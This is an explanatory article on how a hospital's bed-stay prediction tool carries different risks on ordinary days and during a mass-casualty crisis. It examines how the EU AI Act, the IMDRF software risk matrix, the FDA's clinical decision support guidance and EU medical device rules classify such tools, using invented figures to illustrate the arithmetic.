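# When the same AI system's risk level depends on the circumstances of its use

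## What does it mean for one AI system to have more than one risk level?

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort systems into levels of risk and attach duties to each level. A spam filter carries few duties or none, while software that helps decide who gets a loan may need testing, documentation and human supervision. Most of these schemes sort systems by purpose, but the harm a system can do also depends on the conditions in which it is used, and the same software may run in calm conditions or desperate ones.

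Suppose a hospital has a tool that predicts how long each patient will need a bed. On an ordinary day, the bed manager uses the predictions to schedule planned operations and draw up the nursing rota. If a prediction is wrong, a bed stands empty or an operation moves to the next day. Then two trains collide nearby, and by evening the hospital has more patients who need intensive care than intensive-care beds. Doctors use the same predictions to decide who gets the last beds, since a patient who needs a bed for two days frees it sooner than one who needs it for two weeks. A wrong prediction can now lead to a patient's death, even though the code hasn't changed since that morning.

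The hospital is hypothetical, but both halves of the example have support in the medical literature. Evidence for the ordinary day comes from *Machine Learning for Intensive Care Unit Length-of-Stay Prediction* (Garber and Okhrin, 2025), which drew on the records of more than 33,000 patients at a Swiss hospital. The study fed predictions into a simulated 50-bed intensive-care unit and found that they improved control of bed occupancy. However, formal prediction models have seen limited use outside research, and many health systems still rely on clinicians' estimates, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*.

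The reasoning behind the crash-day use predates the software. *Frailty Triage*, a 2020 ethics paper, sets out the argument that when ventilators are short, putting patients with shorter predicted needs first lets staff treat more people and so save more lives. Guidance in the British Medical Association's *COVID-19* note of the same year would have ruled out intensive treatment, in a severe shortage, for patients whose likely time on support exceeded a threshold. In *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,083 German patients to simulate ten policies for reallocating intensive-care beds, one of which ranked patients by length of stay. They used recorded stays, which doctors cannot know when deciding whom to treat, and defended the choice on the ground that machine learning may eventually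 predict them. Their policies included taking a bed away from a patient already in it, which German law forbade when they wrote. The doctors in the example face the milder question of who gets a free bed.

### Risk, tiers and who carries the duties

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A risk tier is a legal or organisational category that determines which duties apply to a system. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on the most advanced AI models, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) define tiers by expected harm and want the response to each tier fixed in advance. The Act uses "high-risk" for the permitted systems that carry the heaviest duties.

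Two parties matter most for these duties. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It also specifies the system's intended purpose, which under the Act includes the context and conditions of use. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the example, a software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, so the hospital is the party on site when the trains collide. A hospital that built its own tool would be both. Pre-market duties, such as testing, documentation or certification, come before anyone uses the system. In-use duties, such as staffing, logging and limits on what the system may decide, apply while it runs.

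Operating conditions are the circumstances in which a system runs: patient load, staffing, available data and time to decide. Caputo and colleagues argue that capability tests alone cannot place a model in a risk tier, because the threat also depends on its users and surroundings. They were mainly concerned with the misuse of very capable models, but the point also applies to a less capable hospital tool.

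### What changes in an emergency

A surge is a rise in demand that strains the staff, space or supplies normally available. A mass-casualty incident is an event whose casualties exceed what local emergency resources can treat in the usual way. Khorram-Manesh, Taskiran Eskici and Gray (2025), in *Enhancing global disaster preparedness*, distinguish this from a multiple-casualty incident, which local services can still manage. The classification therefore depends on local capacity as well as the number of injured people. Thirty injured passengers might overwhelm a rural hospital but be manageable for a large city trauma centre.

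The Institute of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2013), an American toolkit for disaster planning, describes three stages of hospital capacity. At conventional capacity, a hospital uses its usual spaces, staff and supplies. At contingency capacity, it departs from daily practice but still gives functionally equivalent care. At crisis capacity, care departs from the usual standards, and patients get the best that circumstances allow. The toolkit also distinguishes an indicator, a measurement or event that predicts a change in demand or resources, from a trigger, the decision point at which care must adapt. In rules for AI, a trigger is the defined condition or decision that moves a system from one set of duties to another. A hospital's declaration of crisis care could serve as both kinds of trigger.

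The goal of treatment also changes. An emergency unit normally seeks the best outcome for each patient, but in a mass-casualty incident staff must find and treat those most likely to benefit, according to the World Health Organization's guidance *Mass Casualty Management in Emergency Units*. They do this by triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they should get treatment given the available resources. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. Shaltout, Elbadri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, note that both lead to deaths, because undertriage delays care for the sickest and overtriage fills hospitals with people who could have waited. The bed tool can also err in either direction. A patient may lose a bed they should have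 had if it predicts too long a stay, and if it predicts too short a stay, the bed goes to someone who will occupy it for weeks.

A disaster also makes the data worse. The Institute of Medicine warns that information in a disaster is often incomplete and contradictory. The patients may also differ from those whose data trained the model. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use, and Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, list catastrophic events among its causes. Length of stay can also shift. *Machine learning to assist clinical decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that in the first COVID-19 wave, average stays in one patient database grew about fourfold for patients who survived and fivefold for those who died.

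Predictions are harder for emergency patients even without a disaster. In *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay*, Wei, Gay and colleagues (2025) built models on three years of records from four Oxford teaching hospitals. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their length-of-stay model scored 0.83 for planned admissions and 0.72 for emergency admissions, which would include everyone brought in from the trains.

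The people who check the tool change too. During the pandemic, the British Medical Association described doctors working in unfamiliar fields at or beyond the limits of their competence, alongside retired colleagues and fast-tracked students. A crash lasts hours instead of months, but it can also leave tired or borrowed staff checking the tool, with less time to notice an odd number. The same prediction can also lead to a different decision. Garber and Okhrin suggest that when demand is high, managers may want to act on a lower predicted probability of a long stay.

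### The arithmetic of the two days

A simple formula puts most of these changes together:

Expected serious harms per day = decisions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × chance that an uncaught error causes serious harm

The numbers below are invented. They show how the factors combine and are not estimates for any real hospital.

| | Ordinary day | Crash day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
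| Decisions | 40 | 120 | 3 times |
| Error rate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 times |
| Share of errors nobody catches | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 times |
| Chance that an uncaught error causes serious harm | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 times |
| Expected serious harms | 0.0008 | 0.72 | 900 times |

On the ordinary day, the tool makes 4 errors, staff miss 0.8 of them on average, and one in a thousand missed errors does serious harm. At that rate, serious harm occurs about once every three and a half years. On the crash day, the tool makes 24 errors, staff miss 14.4 of them on average, and one in twenty missed errors does serious harm.

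Most of the 900-fold rise in expected harm comes from the higher stakes. Had the error rate stayed at 0.10, expected harm would still have risen 450-fold. Had the stakes stayed the same while everything else got worse, it would have risen only 18-fold. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see the error rate double and miss nearly all of the change. The staff's ability to catch errors also matters more here than the model's accuracy. If staff caught errors as well on the crash day as on any other, expected harm would fall from 0.72 to 0.24, while restoring the model's usual accuracy would only lower it to 0.36.

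These figures describe single days, but the risk over a tool's whole life also depends on how often the bad days occur. If a crash day happened once a year, it would account for about 71% of the year's expected harm, and if it happened once in ten years, it would account for about a fifth of the decade's.

The formula also leaves out whether errors occur together. An error rate of 0.20 might mean that about 24 of the 120 predictions are wrong in every crash, or that all the predictions are right in four crashes out of five and a single fault, such as a broken feed of laboratory results, makes all 120 wrong in the fifth. The expected harm is 0.72 in both cases, but in the second it consists of 3.6 serious harms in one night and none on the others, which a hospital and the public may judge very differently. A model that scores every patient makes this pattern possible. Wei and colleagues' model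 produced a prediction for every patient every day, whereas clinicians had recorded discharge predictions for only 3% to 5% of admissions. Human errors can also lean in one direction. For emergency patients, 54% of the clinicians' predicted discharge dates were too early and 24% were too late.

A larger omission is the harm that would occur without the tool. Somebody will go without a bed on the crash day whatever the software predicts, so the tool's effect is the difference between the results with it and the results doctors would get alone. A tool with a crash-day score of 0.72 could therefore reduce harm or increase it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors working alone would misjudge 30% of the cases and that nothing else changed. Expected harm without the tool would be 1.08, so using it would prevent 0.36 serious harms. If the doctors would misjudge only 15%, expected harm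 without the tool would be 0.54, so using it would add 0.18.

The limited evidence on this baseline is mixed. In the study by Wei and colleagues, clinicians named the right discharge day in 21% of their predictions for emergency patients. When the researchers sorted stays into four bands, the model put 44% of emergency cases in the correct band and the clinicians 40%. The model did better on long stays, recognising 37% of the patients who stayed more than two weeks, against 2% for the clinicians. The clinicians did better on patients who left within two days (70% against 65%) and much better on stays of three to six days (56% against 29%). Some of the clinicians' advantage on shorter stays is optimism, since people who expect early discharge will be right about the patients who do leave early. But a doctor choosing who gets the last bed needs to tell short stays from long ones, and neither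 the model nor the clinicians did that well. The comparison also covers only the few patients for whom clinicians had made predictions, and the study did not look at mass casualties.

Caputo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty at an expert meeting on risk tiers. They concluded that developers should weigh benefits alongside risks, but that benefits are still too hard to measure to compare the two reliably.

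### Three possible rules

A rule for the bed tool has to specify which day's number counts. The rule could set the tier by the tool's stated purpose. If the provider's documents describe a tool for planning bed use, it goes in whatever tier the law gives to bed planning, and the train crash does not change that tier.

A rule could instead set the risk tier by the worst foreseeable conditions. If someone could have foreseen that doctors short of beds would consult the predictions, the duties that apply to the tool on a crash day would apply all year, even on quiet days.

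Alternatively, the tier could switch when conditions change. Light duties would apply to the tool on ordinary days, and a different set would apply from when a trigger occurs until the hospital returns to normal. Somebody would have to define the trigger and decide who may declare it.

An emergency can loosen the rules for an AI system as well as tighten them, though the arithmetic might suggest that they should only tighten. Tightening could mean requiring a second doctor to confirm each bed decision. Loosening often happens through derogations, which are legal permissions to depart from a rule in stated circumstances. In the Institute of Medicine's scenario of an influenza pandemic, waivers for the ambulance services are already under way as emergency calls exceed what the crews can handle. A regulator could do both in one order, by letting the hospital use a version of the tool that nobody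 has yet certified but forbidding staff to act on its predictions without a doctor's signature.

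## When does an emergency use become high-risk under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act sets a system's risk tier by its intended purpose, which the provider specifies before the system reaches the market. A few permissions in the Act depend on circumstances, such as police use of live facial recognition against an imminent threat to life, but high-risk classification does not. An emergency use is therefore high-risk only if the provider intended it from the start, or if somebody later gives the system a new purpose that falls in the high-risk tier.

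The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, with high-risk just below the practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, give the fullest official account of which systems are high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission reads it and include worked examples from emergency services.

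### Two routes into the high-risk tier

Article 6(1) of the Act covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the legal requirements. Whether a product needs that check depends on the law for that kind of product, which for hospital software is mostly the EU's rules for medical devices. Some of these laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow official standards, but the European Commission says that a system is still high-risk if its manufacturer does this.

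A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, as with software that monitors a train's speed to prevent collisions. It is also one if its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider meant it for. The Commission gives the example of software that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A program that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst a fault can do is leave the house cold or raise the bill.

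The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirmed both parts of this test. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as service efficiency or convenience are not safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety do qualify.

The failure test comes closest of anything in Article 6 to depending on operating conditions, because how dangerous a fault is depends on where and when a product runs. The Commission notes that a smart door lock may qualify depending on its design and the foreseeable conditions of its use, especially around children. But the test applies only to components of regulated products. A hospital's standalone bed-planning program is not a component of such a product, so on this route it is high-risk only if it is itself a medical device that needs third-party assessment.

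Article 6(2) bases high-risk classification on a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services, and within each area only the listed uses count. The Commission can add uses through a formal legal procedure, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. A regulator cannot add a use on the spot during a disaster, even if a tool proves dangerous.

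For these listed uses, the Commission considers only the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The listed use need not be the system's main purpose. For example, a bank's system for calculating capital requirements is high-risk if the bank also intends to use it to score individual loan applicants.

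The provider must make the assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and the tier applies whether or not the system is in use. The tier of the hospital's bed tool therefore depends on what the provider had written by the day of sale, possibly years before the crash.

Adding human review does not change the tier either, because the system's purpose stays the same and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A provider of triage software therefore cannot leave the high-risk tier by requiring a doctor to sign each decision.

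### The four exemptions

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of four things. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates. It may improve the result of work a person has already finished. It may detect patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, as long as it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing and searching files.

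The Commission wants providers to read these exemptions narrowly. Software that flags contradictions in a doctor's finished notes might qualify as improving completed work, but software that proposes a different triage category would not, because it changes the outcome for the patient. Scoring or ranking information goes beyond a procedural task, and making a recommendation about a particular case goes beyond a preparatory one. How staff use the output can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but requiring human involvement is not enough by itself.

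A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, including their health. A tool that predicts how long a particular patient will need a bed probably does this, so if its purpose put it on the list, the exemptions would be unlikely to apply.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The July Regulation shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

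### Emergency calls, dispatch and triage

The most important entry for emergencies is point 5(d) of Annex III. It covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize those dispatches. It then adds the words "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

This last phrase is hard to parse. Grammatically, the "of" belongs with "dispatching", so the entry appears to cover systems that dispatch triage systems. But triage is a way of sorting patients, so it can't be dispatched as an ambulance can. In one paragraph of the draft, the Commission follows the literal wording and lists systems for dispatching triage systems as a separate type. A few paragraphs later, it says that triage systems which are not medical devices are themselves high-risk under point 5(d). Its example is a tool that prioritises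 patients in an emergency department without making clinical assessments, which the Commission calls high-risk because the tool sets priorities in "the dispatching of" triage systems.

The draft therefore leaves little doubt that triage software for an emergency department is high-risk, even if the reasoning is strained. However, it does not define emergency triage, and its section on the term's meaning covers only how the entry relates to medical-device law. A triage tool that is a medical device is classified through the product route if it meets that route's conditions, and otherwise under point 5(d).

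Point 5(d) probably classifies a system by its intended use, because the entry begins with what a system is "intended" to do and the Commission decides most of its examples on that basis. A lawyer might still argue that actual use matters, which would make the crash day relevant to the classification. The argument would rest on the Commission's passing remark that the entries in Annex III use the phrase "intended to be used", with point 5(d) as one of two exceptions.

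Those examples come in pairs that are close enough to show where the Commission draws the line.

| Task | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Transcribes calls and picks out keywords (outside point 5(d)) | Judges how severe or urgent a call is |
| Wildfires | Models how a fire might spread (outside point 5(d)) | Triggers dispatch, or recommends where to send crews |
| Casualties | Maps where casualties are and shows measured facts about them (listed but exempt) | Puts patients in order of priority |

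The two kinds of call software may share most of their technology. The transcription tool helps when a line is poor or a caller is panicking, so the call-taker doesn't have to ask the caller to repeat things. The high-risk tool also produces transcripts, but it compares the call with earlier ones and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. It is high-risk even though it only assists the call-taker. A tool that flags life-threatening calls in a queue is also high-risk, even if a person decides which calls to answer.

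A supervisor with a backlog of calls might use the transcription tool's keywords to choose which callers get an ambulance first. The tool would then do much of what the classifier does, but its risk tier would stay the same because the provider sold it for transcription.

Besides the two wildfire examples, the Commission describes software that interprets weather data before a probable fire or flood to help decide where to station crews and equipment. This use is on the list of high-risk uses, but the software is exempt as preparatory because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. That reason is hard to reconcile with the treatment of the dispatch tool, which is high-risk even though it also supports human decisions without replacing them. The difference seems to be that the exempt software supplies background information instead of a recommendation, and does so before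 the emergency begins. If the timing matters, a provider that sold the same software for use during a fire could lose the exemption.

The casualty map collects information from first responders, drones and sensors, and can show facts such as body temperature. It is exempt because it does not evaluate those facts. Colouring each casualty by urgency would make it a triage tool. Even adding a button that sorts casualties by temperature might make it one, given the Commission's view of ranking.

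### The bed-planning tool

One example in the draft closely resembles the hospital's tool. The Commission says that software which estimates healing time for room and bed management falls outside point 5(d) because that purpose is not listed. The Commission does not mention shortages or the ranking of patients in this example. The example also addresses only point 5(d), so a tool that qualifies as a medical device could still be high-risk through the product route.

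On the crash day, doctors start using the predictions to decide who gets the last beds. Under the draft's principles, this does not make the tool high-risk, because the provider fixed its purpose before the sale and the doctors are using it outside that purpose. If the provider could have expected this use, it is "reasonably foreseeable misuse" under the Act.

The Act addresses this kind of misuse mainly through duties on systems that are already high-risk. Article 9 requires their providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a bed planner that isn't high-risk has no such duty, even if it is obvious that doctors short of beds will look at its predictions of how long each patient will need one.

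The answer changes if the provider mentions the crisis use. Suppose the provider promises in a sales brochure that the tool will help doctors choose between patients when beds run out. Uses described in sales materials are part of the intended purpose, and one high-risk use among several is enough to make the tool high-risk. If choosing between patients counts as emergency triage, the tool is high-risk all year, including on quiet days when the bed manager uses it only for the nursing rota. The Act then works much like a rule based on the worst foreseeable conditions, except that the provider chooses which conditions to mention. A provider that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has a reason to leave the crisis use out of its documents, even if it expects hospitals to use the tool that way.

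It is also unclear whether ranking patients for intensive care counts as emergency triage. A provider could argue that point 5(d) covers only the first response to an emergency, from the call to the emergency department, and that intensive care comes later. The Commission describes the list as exhaustive, which supports this narrow reading. But the Commission says these systems are included because of the danger they pose to life and health in very critical situations. That reason applies at least as strongly to allocating the last intensive-care bed as to ordering the emergency-department queue. The draft has no example that settles the question.

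### Does the hospital become a provider?

Under Article 25, an organisation that did not develop a system can still take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page summarises three ways this happens: the organisation rebrands a system, substantially modifies it, or changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Only the third, in Article 25(1)(c), could apply to the hospital, and it requires both that the hospital has modified the tool's intended purpose and that the new purpose is high-risk under Article 6.

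The article applies to deployers, so a hospital must be able to modify the tool's purpose somehow, but the Act does not explain whether that takes a formal decision, a technical change or merely a different use. The Act defines the purpose by the provider's materials, which deployers do not normally write. On a strict reading, a hospital that uses the tool differently misuses it without modifying its purpose, and this part of the article would have little effect.

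Whether an emergency use becomes high-risk most plausibly depends on how deliberate and settled the new use is. If one doctor glances at a prediction while choosing between two patients, it would be hard to argue that the hospital has given the tool a new purpose. But if the hospital's disaster plan tells staff to rank patients by predicted length of stay, the hospital has chosen a new use in advance and put it in writing, much as a provider does in its instructions. The case for a new purpose is stronger still if the hospital's IT department adds a screen that lists patients in that order.

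The case would be harder if the medical director ordered every ward to use the predictions for that night only. The order would be deliberate and hospital-wide but also improvised and temporary, and Article 25 has no rule about how long a change must last.

If the hospital did become the provider, it would take on pre-market duties for a tool it was already using, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. For a listed use such as triage, a provider can carry out the assessment itself, but no hospital could complete all these duties during an emergency. Unless an authority granted a derogation under Article 46, the hospital would have to break the law or stop using predictions that might be helping its patients.

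This gives hospitals a reason not to plan for emergency use. A hospital that writes the crisis use into its disaster plan a year ahead has time to test the tool and meet the duties, but the plan is also the best evidence that the hospital changed the tool's purpose. If it improvises instead, it can more easily argue that it is still only a deployer, although its patients are in more danger.

Regulation 2026/1744 also affects how much help the hospital would get. When somebody else becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible as provider for that specific system, but it must cooperate. The European Parliament and Council specified that, where relevant, this includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system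 is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

A clear sentence in the instructions can thus help keep the bed planner out of the high-risk tier. It also removes the provider's duty to assist a hospital that ignores it. That hospital would then have to document and test a model it did not build, with no right under Article 25 to the information it needed.

The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain in more detail when the three situations arise. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, listed the rules on responsibilities along the value chain among the subjects for which guidance was still being developed. For now, a hospital's lawyers can say that planned ranking carries a greater legal risk than a doctor's glance at the screen, but they cannot say exactly when a hospital becomes a provider.

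### General-purpose assistants and systems in parts

A doctor with no bed-planning tool might paste patients' notes into a general-purpose chatbot and ask who needs a bed most. If the provider's materials present the chatbot as suitable for a wide range of tasks and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, even if the materials never mention triage. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The limits must be concrete and consistent across all the materials, so a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows a nurse using the chatbot for triage.

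Foreseeability therefore matters more for a general assistant than for a specialised tool. When doctors use the bed planner in a crisis, that use affects its tier only if the provider's materials include it, whereas similar use of an unrestricted assistant helps to make the assistant high-risk. A provider might challenge the assistant's classification in court, because the Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and the Commission would be inferring a purpose from what the provider failed to rule out.

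Providers of general assistants will probably respond by writing clearer exclusions. A hospital that used the assistant for triage despite such an exclusion would face the same uncertainty as with the bed planner, because Article 25(1)(c) also covers general-purpose systems.

A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. One module could predict how long each patient will stay, another count the free beds, and a third sort the patients. The Commission would assess these as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influenced decisions about individuals. An exemption that one module could claim alone would then not apply. The same principle covers AI agents that act together towards a listed purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to such a purpose stay outside the tier.

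The rules are less clear when one system supplies its output to a separate one. The Commission says that a bank's system for calculating capital requirements does not become high-risk just because a different system uses its output to score loan applicants. By analogy, a bed planner that supplied predictions to a separate triage tool might not be high-risk, so that the high-risk duties applied only to the triage tool. But the rule on combined systems suggests that the planner would be high-risk, because its predictions would influence who got a bed. The Commission leaves whether the two count as one system to be assessed case by case.

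### Enforcement and dates

Providers classify their own systems, and market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules, can check the classification. An authority can require a misclassified system to meet the high-risk requirements, and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

The special procedure for this may not cover the bed planner. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 80* page, the procedure applies to systems that a provider has classed as non-high-risk under Article 6(3), which contains the four exemptions. The bed planner's provider would instead claim that the tool's purpose was never on the list. Authorities also have general powers of investigation, but they would have to know about the tool to use them.

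The database would not help an authority much in finding the tools doctors might turn to in a disaster. The provider of the casualty map has to register it, and the Commission encourages organisations that buy such systems to look them up. But the provider of a bed planner outside Annex III does not have to register it or record why it is not high-risk. The authority would therefore find exempt Annex III tools in the database, but not tools outside the annex.

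Two authorities might also share one case. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a hospital used an assistant built this way for triage, the assistant's maker would answer to the AI Office and the hospital would answer to a national authority.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the product route. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). If the trains collided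 in December 2026, the hospital would have no high-risk duties under the Act, whatever it did with the predictions, though other laws would still apply.

Under the new dates, triage software that is not a medical device comes under the high-risk duties eight months before a medical device that goes through the product route, even though the medical device may have more influence on treatment. Some systems will meet the conditions of both routes. The European Parliament and Council specified that these systems follow the assessment procedure in the product law, but did not expressly say which date applies to them.

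Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital that starts to rank patients with an old bed planner changes the tool's use but not its design, and the Regulation has no express rule on whether the duties then apply.

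As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines on classification. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from a compliance company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The May draft uses the postponed dates, but it predates the July changes to the definition of a safety component, so its section on the product route will need updating.

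## How do medical software rules account for urgency?

Medical-device rules account for urgency more directly than the EU AI Act does. An international risk matrix sorts software partly by how ill the patient is. Under an American test, the software's status depends on whether a clinician has time to check its advice. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation sets a program's class by the worst harm that a decision based on its output may cause. But none of the three changes the software's status when a hospital runs out of staff or beds.

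These rules call the provider the "manufacturer" and usually refer to "intended use", which means much the same as "intended purpose" in the AI Act.

### The international risk matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers programs that serve a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. It puts each program in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

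The software's category depends partly on the patient's condition. A condition is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. A serious condition also calls for accurate diagnosis or timely treatment, but a short delay does not normally threaten the patient's life. A non-serious condition progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment.

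The category also depends on what the clinician does with the output. Software counts as treating or diagnosing if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and the IMDRF includes triage in this category. It counts as informing clinical management if it sets out options or gathers information without prompting immediate action.

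| Use of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

The IMDRF gives two examples of software that turns people's health data into a risk score to guide what their doctors do next. It places the software in category I if the score is for migraine, and in category III if it is for colorectal cancer in a high-risk group. The software does the same job in both examples, but the category is higher for the cancer score because the condition is more serious.

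The IMDRF links urgency to the clinician's ability to catch mistakes. In a critical condition, time pressure can leave the user less able to reflect on the output, whereas a serious condition normally leaves time to notice a bad recommendation. In the train crash calculation, this corresponds to the share of errors nobody catches. The matrix accounts for time pressure from the progression of the disease, but not from the number of patients waiting.

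If the provider states that a program can be used for several conditions, the matrix puts it in the highest category that applies to any of them. Conditions that the provider could foresee but does not mention do not affect the category.

One IMDRF provision comes close to addressing staffing. It treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software for it without specialist support, so the absence of an expert can raise the category. But the tired or borrowed doctors of the crash day are still professionals, and the provider did not plan for an expert to be absent.

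The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements this scheme but adds no new categories. It lists features that providers should describe and questions they might ask about risk, including whether the user has enough time to review the basis for an output and whether the software creates a single point of failure. None of the questions concerns how many staff are on duty or how many beds are free.

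The 2025 document treats two identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. A bed planner and a crisis triage tool could therefore share all their code and still carry different risks. The document also notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests assuming that the software does fail and estimating the consequences. That approach would suit the crash day, when most of the extra harm came from the consequences of an error.

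Neither document is law. Each country's regulator decides how far to follow them.

### The American test for decision support

In the United States, an earlier question is whether the software is a medical device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the Food and Drug Administration dated 29 January, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

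1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

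A program that fails any of the four remains a device, and its provider may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

The FDA considers that software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind its output. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

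Some of the FDA's examples differ only in urgency. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If a program with the same functions predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The FDA will not enforce the rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it will regulate software that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

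Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software dealt with time pressure under Criterion 3. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA reasoned at the time that heavy automation and time pressure make software more likely to replace a clinician's judgement than to support it. In January 2026 the FDA moved time pressure to Criterion 4. The 6 January version still mentioned time under Criterion 3, which an article in the National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted that mention on 29 January, but many of its examples of time-critical software still cite both criteria.

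The move changed the legal argument more than the result. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged, and notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. But the new position is probably easier to defend. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's complaint that the 2022 guidance added a time test that is not in the statute. The statute does require that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, which a clinician with no time cannot do.

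Another change in 2026 had more practical effect. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation failed Criterion 3. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Time-critical software cannot benefit, because it fails Criterion 4. It therefore matters more than before whether software counts as time-critical, but the boundary of that category is undefined.

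### Rule 11 of the EU Medical Devices Regulation

The EU puts medical devices in four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro* explains that the class depends on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks, and that higher classes have stricter requirements. These requirements include assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

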